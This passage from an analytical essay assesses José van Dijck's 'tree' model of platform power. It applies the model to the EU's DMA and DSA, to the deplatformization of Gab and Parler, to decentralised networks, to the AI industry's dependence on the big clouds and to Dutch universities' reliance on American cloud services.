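The Commission's final decision on whether to name AWS and Azure as gatekeepers is late. In October, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a draft was ready. On 6 December the Commission had still not named either service, according to *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026), though two unnamed sources had told Reuters that it would. The companies would have six months to comply after designation.

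The European Union forbids gatekeepers from using non-public data that business users generate on a designated service to compete with those users. Amazon's marketplace is already designated, so Amazon may not use a seller's sales figures there to plan a competing product. Designating its cloud would extend the ban to data generated by the companies that rent its servers. Europe would then have dealt with both parts of Khan's complaint, but by restricting the use of data rather than by banning Amazon from owning both businesses.

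A different law, the Data Act, already makes it somewhat easier to switch cloud providers. Since September 2025, providers of every size have had to let customers leave with no more than two months' notice and take their data with them. From 12 January 2027, they will not be allowed to charge for the move. But a hospital that built its patient app around Amazon's own database and AI tools would still have to rebuild parts of it elsewhere, which may cost more than the fee and contractual obstacles the law removes.

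### The Digital Services Act and Napoli's problem

The Digital Services Act (DSA), also from 2022, deals with content. It keeps the European counterpart of Section 230, under which a company that hosts other people's posts is not liable for illegal ones it does not know about. It also adds duties that grow with the size of the service. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year whether their services endanger, for example, elections, public debate or children's well-being. They must reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the DSA, €120 million on the social network X, partly for its misleading blue check marks.

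This partly solves Napoli's problem, because concern about public debate now has its own legal basis. It also answers the question van Dijck left open. Europe gave social networks a separate status with separate duties, instead of making them choose between being infrastructure and being media.

### The links that remain

The DMA's ban on combining data without consent covers only some of the Google services used in Dutch classrooms. The services the Commission designated in 2023 included the Chrome browser and Google Search, but not Google Classroom, Google Docs or the Chromebook's operating system. Google therefore needs consent to combine a pupil's searches with work done in Classroom. The ban does not stop it from combining data from Classroom and Docs, although data protection law still applies. The ban also does not cover anonymised data, the other risk that Kerssens and van Dijck raised.

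The same gap affects cross-sectorization. The ban on combining data applies only if at least one of the services is designated, and the Commission designates services in the trunk. The ban would not cover a company that linked a health service directly to an insurance service. Gatekeepers are also free to keep buying or building services in new sectors and to own data centres and undersea cables.

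The rules also treat each gatekeeper separately. Neither the DMA nor the DSA has a category for a group of companies that jointly run an ecosystem, though ordinary competition law still bans collusion. Van Dijck's evidence of coordination was weak, so the lawmakers seem justified in leaving this out.

### Resemblance and influence

The podcast *Reimagining the Internet* calls van Dijck's research "foundational to European regulation like the Digital Services Act" in its description of the episode *The Netherlands’ most important sociologist is building the other DPI*. The episode page does not name an official who used her work or a document that cites it. In the interview, recorded soon after the two laws passed, van Dijck does not claim credit for them. She explains the tree and says regulators are asking the kind of questions it raises, such as whether a school that uses one company's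 infrastructure can run another company's service on it.

The tree article is unlikely to have started the process, because the Commission was already consulting the public on rules for gatekeepers in June 2020, a month before the article came out. The article could still have affected the details, and van Dijck's earlier books and articles could have reached officials sooner. Showing either influence would require a citation in the Commission's preparatory papers or a statement from someone who drafted the laws.

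The overlap between the DMA's list and the trunk is weak evidence that the DMA borrowed from the tree, because anyone listing the largest digital services in 2020 would have named much the same ones. The word "gatekeeper" doesn't settle the question either, because van Dijck took the related term "gatekeeping" in the tree article from earlier research on Facebook. There is clearer evidence that van Dijck borrowed from EU law, since in the podcast she fills the trunk with "very large online platforms", which is the DSA's term.

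## How the model fares in later research, policy and AI

The European laws restrict what large companies may do to the businesses that depend on their services. A year after the tree article appeared online, van Dijck and her Utrecht colleagues de Winkel and Schäfer (2021) examined a harsher use of the same power in *Deplatformization and the governance of the platform ecosystem*. Companies can deny a whole platform the hosting, payment, app-store and other services it needs to work online, a practice the paper named *deplatformization*. This differs from *deplatforming*, which means removing a user, as Twitter did with Donald Trump in January 2021.

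### How companies shut out Gab

Gab is an American social network that welcomed people whom Twitter and Facebook had banned, many of them on the far right. Apple rejected its app, and Google removed it from the Play Store in August 2017. The website still worked, but it needed a registrar, the company through which a site holds its domain name. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Gab complied when its registrar demanded that it ban a white nationalist who had posted antisemitic threats.

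Most of the other refusals came in 2018. Microsoft stopped hosting Gab on its Azure cloud that year. On 27 October a man who had posted on Gab murdered eleven people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh. Three days later the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR, 2018) reported that another host, Joyent, had rejected Gab and that the payment companies PayPal and Stripe had blocked it. GoDaddy, by then Gab's registrar, told Gab to move its domain name to another registrar.

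App stores and payment are in the trunk of van Dijck's tree, domain names belong with the roots, and cloud hosting is on the border between the two. Of the companies involved, only Apple, Google and Microsoft are among the Big Five, and refusals by PayPal, Stripe, Joyent and GoDaddy caused much of the damage. The case supports van Dijck's claim that whoever runs an intermediary service can decide who gets access, but it gives less support to her emphasis on five companies.

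Gab was back online about a week later with a new registrar, Epik. De Wilde de Ligny and de Winkel (2026) found in *A view from the fringes* that Gab relies on support from its community instead of the usual model of making money from data. Being shut out had become part of its appeal, because supporters valued it for opposing mainstream platforms.

Gab's survival shows that a service needs the trunk's intermediary platforms to reach a mass audience, but not to stay online. Gab could do without them because its small, committed public would put up with the inconvenience, which a hospital could hardly expect of its patients.

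Parler, another network popular with the American right, was more exposed. Quartz's *Amazon's Parler ban displays Big Tech's power over online speech* recounts how Apple and Google removed its app on 9 January 2021, after extremists had used Parler to coordinate the attack on the US Capitol. Amazon stopped hosting Parler the next day, which took it offline for about a month. The three companies were all reacting to the same attack and may not have coordinated, but the effect on Parler was much the same as if they had.

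Private companies refused to host Gab without the involvement of a court or public body, which is a problem even if few people would blame them for refusing. Van Dijck, de Winkel and Schäfer (2024) argue in *Deplatforming and deplatformization as governance strategies* that technology companies use deplatformization both to remove toxic content and to consolidate their power over the ecosystem. They ask whether companies, states, civil society or all of them jointly should be responsible. In the interview *Deplatformization, platform governance and global geopolitics*, van Dijck calls for a more active role for public institutions.

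That would not remove the danger, because a government that could order a host to drop Gab could also order it to drop a newspaper. There is a good case for different rules at different layers, since a social network can delete one post, whereas a registrar can only take down the whole site, including its lawful content. Companies near the roots should probably need a stronger reason to refuse service, and those they refuse should be able to appeal to someone independent.

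### Decentralisation by degrees

Van Dijck has also tried to help build an alternative. Reimagining the Internet describes PubHubs as an attempt to create a decentralised, privacy-focused social network for Dutch public institutions. Each institution has its own hub, where its members talk to one another. A central login serves all the hubs, so a library or school can run its own conversations without building an identity system.

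This mixture fits an argument that van Dijck later made with the researcher Mathilde Sanders about networks such as Mastodon and Bluesky, which attract people who want to leave Facebook or X. *Decentralized online social networks* (Sanders and van Dijck, 2025) argues that the choice between such networks and those platforms is "neither categorical nor binary". Decentralisation has a technical side, which includes open-source software, protocols and data servers, and an organisational side, which includes ownership, content moderation and the business model. A network can be centralised in some of these respects and decentralised in others.

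A network for schools, for example, might keep pupils' data on each school's server but employ one team of moderators for all the schools, since a small school could not afford its own team. Because public values sometimes conflict, Sanders and van Dijck offer their framework as a way to discuss such trade-offs.

Gab shows why the organisational side matters. In 2019 it rebuilt its site on Mastodon's open-source code, which anyone may use, and so became harder to shut down. Many of the independent moderators who ran other Mastodon servers then refused to exchange posts with it, which limited its reach.

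Sanders and van Dijck make it harder to treat decentralisation as good in itself, though they do not reject the federated European tree of the 2020 article. A city that wanted to build part of that tree would have to decide which functions to share, who should own them and which public value should take priority.

### AI and the three large clouds

The tree article says very little about artificial intelligence. Van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari (2024) made the most direct attempt to extend its approach, in *Big AI*. They use the term "Big AI" for AI's dependence on the infrastructure, resources and investments of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

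They first gathered examples of investments and partnerships by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Microsoft's Azure was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Stability AI and Hugging Face had made Amazon their preferred cloud, while Anthropic, Cohere and Midjourney had chosen Google. All three companies also gave start-ups free cloud credits and technical help. A start-up that builds its product with these credits may find it expensive to move when the credits run out.

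They then collected the companies' product pages in January 2023 and sorted 852 cloud offerings into categories. Only 86 were in the category for AI and machine learning, but Google mentioned these terms in the documentation of 49.2 per cent of its products, Microsoft in 36.8 per cent and Amazon in 9 per cent. The companies also sold AI products for particular sectors, such as Google's service for analysing medical text. One product in Amazon's marketplace turned any video source into an AI-enabled camera for the police.

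The product counts show how the companies describe and connect their services, but not how much customers use them. Amazon's low figure could partly reflect how it writes its manuals. The partnerships are better evidence of dependence, although van der Vlist and his co-authors chose prominent examples rather than a sample. The study is also not an independent test of the tree, because van der Vlist drew the tree and prize money awarded to van Dijck paid for part of the research. *Platform power in AI* (Luitse, 2024) also identifies Amazon, Microsoft and Google as dominant developers of AI infrastructure, but it appeared in a journal issue that van Dijck co-edited.

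### Where chips, models and assistants belong

*Big AI* divides AI into a stack of infrastructure, models and applications. The 2020 drawing shows chips among the tree's roots but has no obvious place for the rest of the stack. The placements below apply van Dijck's definitions but are not her own.

| Part of AI | Likely place in the tree | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, such as Nvidia's | Roots | The drawing already puts chips there |
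| Rented computing power | Border between roots and trunk | It is a cloud service, whose place van Dijck leaves unsettled |
| Models that other companies build on | Trunk | They connect computing power with applications in many sectors |
| General assistants, such as ChatGPT | Trunk | They stand between users and many sectors |
| An AI tool for reading hospital scans | Branches | It serves one sector |

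AI assistants fit the tree least well. An intermediary platform in the tree connects people with a sector, but an assistant can also do part of the sector's work. A traditional search engine sends someone with a question about a rash to a health website, whereas an assistant can answer the question itself. The website then loses the visitor, even though the assistant may have been trained on its pages.

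The preprint *From the Platform Society to the AI Society* describes a larger change, "from governing interaction to governing cognition itself". This seems too strong as a description of everything people do with AI, much of which is routine office work. But it does identify a gap in van Dijck's tree, which shows who controls access and data but has no place for the power to decide what an AI system will write when someone asks it about an election.

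Helmond (2026), in *The Platformization of Everything*, sees more continuity. In her view, platforms have changed how they expand but are still platforms. Her examples include the end of the Facebook Like button on other companies' websites, which had illustrated her original idea of platformization, and Suncatcher, Google's plan to put AI computing in space.

Helmond also warns that researchers have weakened the word "platformization" by using it for any kind of digitisation. She now reserves it for the work of making a practice or sector "platform-ready". For example, a hospital digitises its paper records by scanning them, and makes them platform-ready by then reorganising them to suit Microsoft's health tools. This distinction is useful for AI because a hospital that runs its own model on its own computers may be using AI without platformizing anything.

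### Do newcomers weaken the Big Five claim?

Nvidia is the clearest exception to van Dijck's account, which located concentrated power in the trunk. It has gained great power from the roots without running a login service, an app store or a search engine. *Big AI* puts Nvidia's share of the global market for GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, at more than 80 per cent. The cloud companies need those chips, though Google and Amazon have developed their own to reduce their dependence on Nvidia.

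OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, reach the public and other businesses with their own products, so the Big Five no longer have the trunk almost to themselves. However, the two companies' investors and suppliers of computing power limit their independence.

After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of its for-profit company. OpenAI was no longer tied to one cloud, and in November it agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon. Anthropic already had Amazon and Google as investors and suppliers. The same month, Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to spending $30 billion on Azure.

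Minority stakes don't give these investors control, and a customer with several suppliers can play them off against one another. But each new supplier comes from the same small group. OpenAI now depends less on Microsoft, but it still depends on the large clouds. This supports van Dijck's idea of rivals that need one another better than her example of Apple's online storage does. Another example came in January 2026, when Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models, including those for Siri, would be based on Google's Gemini models.

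The model's focus on five companies has therefore held up less well than the idea behind it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell the computing power that other AI companies need, while Apple and Meta have no comparable cloud business. A current version of the tree would need to include Nvidia in the roots and OpenAI and Anthropic in the trunk. It would also need to show investments, which the original leaves out.

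### Public money with conditions

Van Dijck's own policy proposals have moved from regulating companies towards building public alternatives. With Fabian Ferrari and the language technologist Antal van den Bosch, she wrote a chapter on AI for *Time to Build a European Digital Ecosystem* (Bria, Ryan and colleagues, 2024). Two foundations, FEPS and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, published the study in December with some funding from the European Parliament, whose views it does not represent.

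The three authors contrast "relentless computing", which treats AI as an end in itself, with "conditional computing", in which public money comes with conditions on how companies develop and use the technology. The conditions would apply to hardware, software and skilled people. A start-up given time on a public supercomputer might have to protect personal data, limit its energy use and offer the public affordable access to what it built.

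They present LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, as the example to follow when buying hardware. It runs on hydropower and uses chips from AMD, whose programming software is open source, unlike Nvidia's. For software, they point to the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, where the British government tied its investment to a not-for-profit model. They also want public funding for research into AI designs that need less energy or different chips.

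Mistral, a French AI company, is an example of what they want to avoid. It ran early experiments on Leonardo, a public European supercomputer, and later trained its model on Nvidia chips rented from CoreWeave, an American cloud company. The public had helped a European company grow, but it still came to depend on American infrastructure.

The same case points to a weakness in the proposal. Conditions bind only those who accept the money, and a promising company can go elsewhere if the conditions are too strict. The authors also say that Europe can influence suppliers as a major buyer, yet they contrast the EU's €2.1 billion for "AI factories", its public computing centres for start-ups, with far larger spending by the technology companies. A supplier with such customers may not change its products for Europe. LUMI doesn't settle the matter either, because its supplier, AMD, is also American.

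The chapter is more convincing on who should benefit from public spending. It describes the economic benefits of AI as "perceived – rather than evidence-based", a judgement that AI's progress since 2024 has weakened. But if the benefits turn out to be large, governments have even more reason to ask what the public will get for its investment.

### Dutch university data in American clouds

In May 2025 van Dijck applied the argument about dependence to her own profession. In *José van Dijck* (2025), an interview for the Dutch academy of sciences (KNAW), she said that fourteen Dutch universities each had their own computing centre fifteen years earlier. Only one such facility remained, the Snellius supercomputer in Amsterdam, and most university data was in American cloud services. Moving data into a cloud was easy and cheap, she said, but getting it out was complicated and costly, and universities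 had lost the expertise to run such systems themselves.

She also warned that technology companies might use data in their clouds to train AI, then sell the resulting tools back to the universities. She gave no example of a company training on a Dutch university's files, but complained that outsiders cannot check because the companies keep their methods secret.

The other danger was a "kill switch" that could deny Europeans access to their own data. Van Dijck connected it with the CLOUD Act, an American law that she said gives the US government access to all data in American cloud services, even on European soil. The law is narrower than that. It lets American authorities use a warrant or another legal order to demand data that a company controls, wherever the servers are. It does not deal with blocking customers' access to their data.

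Cutting off a customer is technically easy, as Amazon showed when it stopped hosting Parler. A government would need a legal power, such as sanctions, to force a company to do this, and a university is an unlikely target. But a university with no other copy of its research data cannot safely ignore even a small risk.

As a remedy, Van Dijck's research consortium had begun testing European software such as Nextcloud, which provides file storage and shared documents. She warned that moving would take time because of universities' existing contracts, privacy checks and technical problems. She wanted the universities to act together through SURF, their shared IT organisation, for much the same reason that Dutch schools had needed a common login.

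### What the stack leaves out

The stack, which van Dijck had argued against in 2020, remained the usual picture in policy, including in work to which she contributed. The study that contains the chapter on conditional computing calls for a "EuroStack", which Bria and colleagues describe as an independent digital infrastructure made up of cloud computing, advanced chips, AI, shared data spaces and high-performance computing. The Rathenau Instituut's 2025 report on digital dependence also used a stack, and even van der Vlist, who drew the tree, used one for AI.

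For many purposes, using a stack instead of a tree does no harm. A government can use a stack to list what to fund and to see where it has no European supplier. The Rathenau Instituut still found the Big Five in one sector after another. The chapter on conditional computing traced Mistral's dependence from its model down to its chips without mentioning a tree.

The EuroStack's list of components, however, includes chips and clouds but does not name app stores, payment, search or login, which van Dijck places in the trunk, the middle of her tree. A hospital could move its patient records to a European cloud running on European chips, and its app would still need approval from Apple and Google to reach most patients' phones. Van Dijck's trunk makes this dependence visible. Policymakers could add the missing services to a stack, but they would also have to show which services depend on which,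 and what a hospital could do if one of them refused to serve it.
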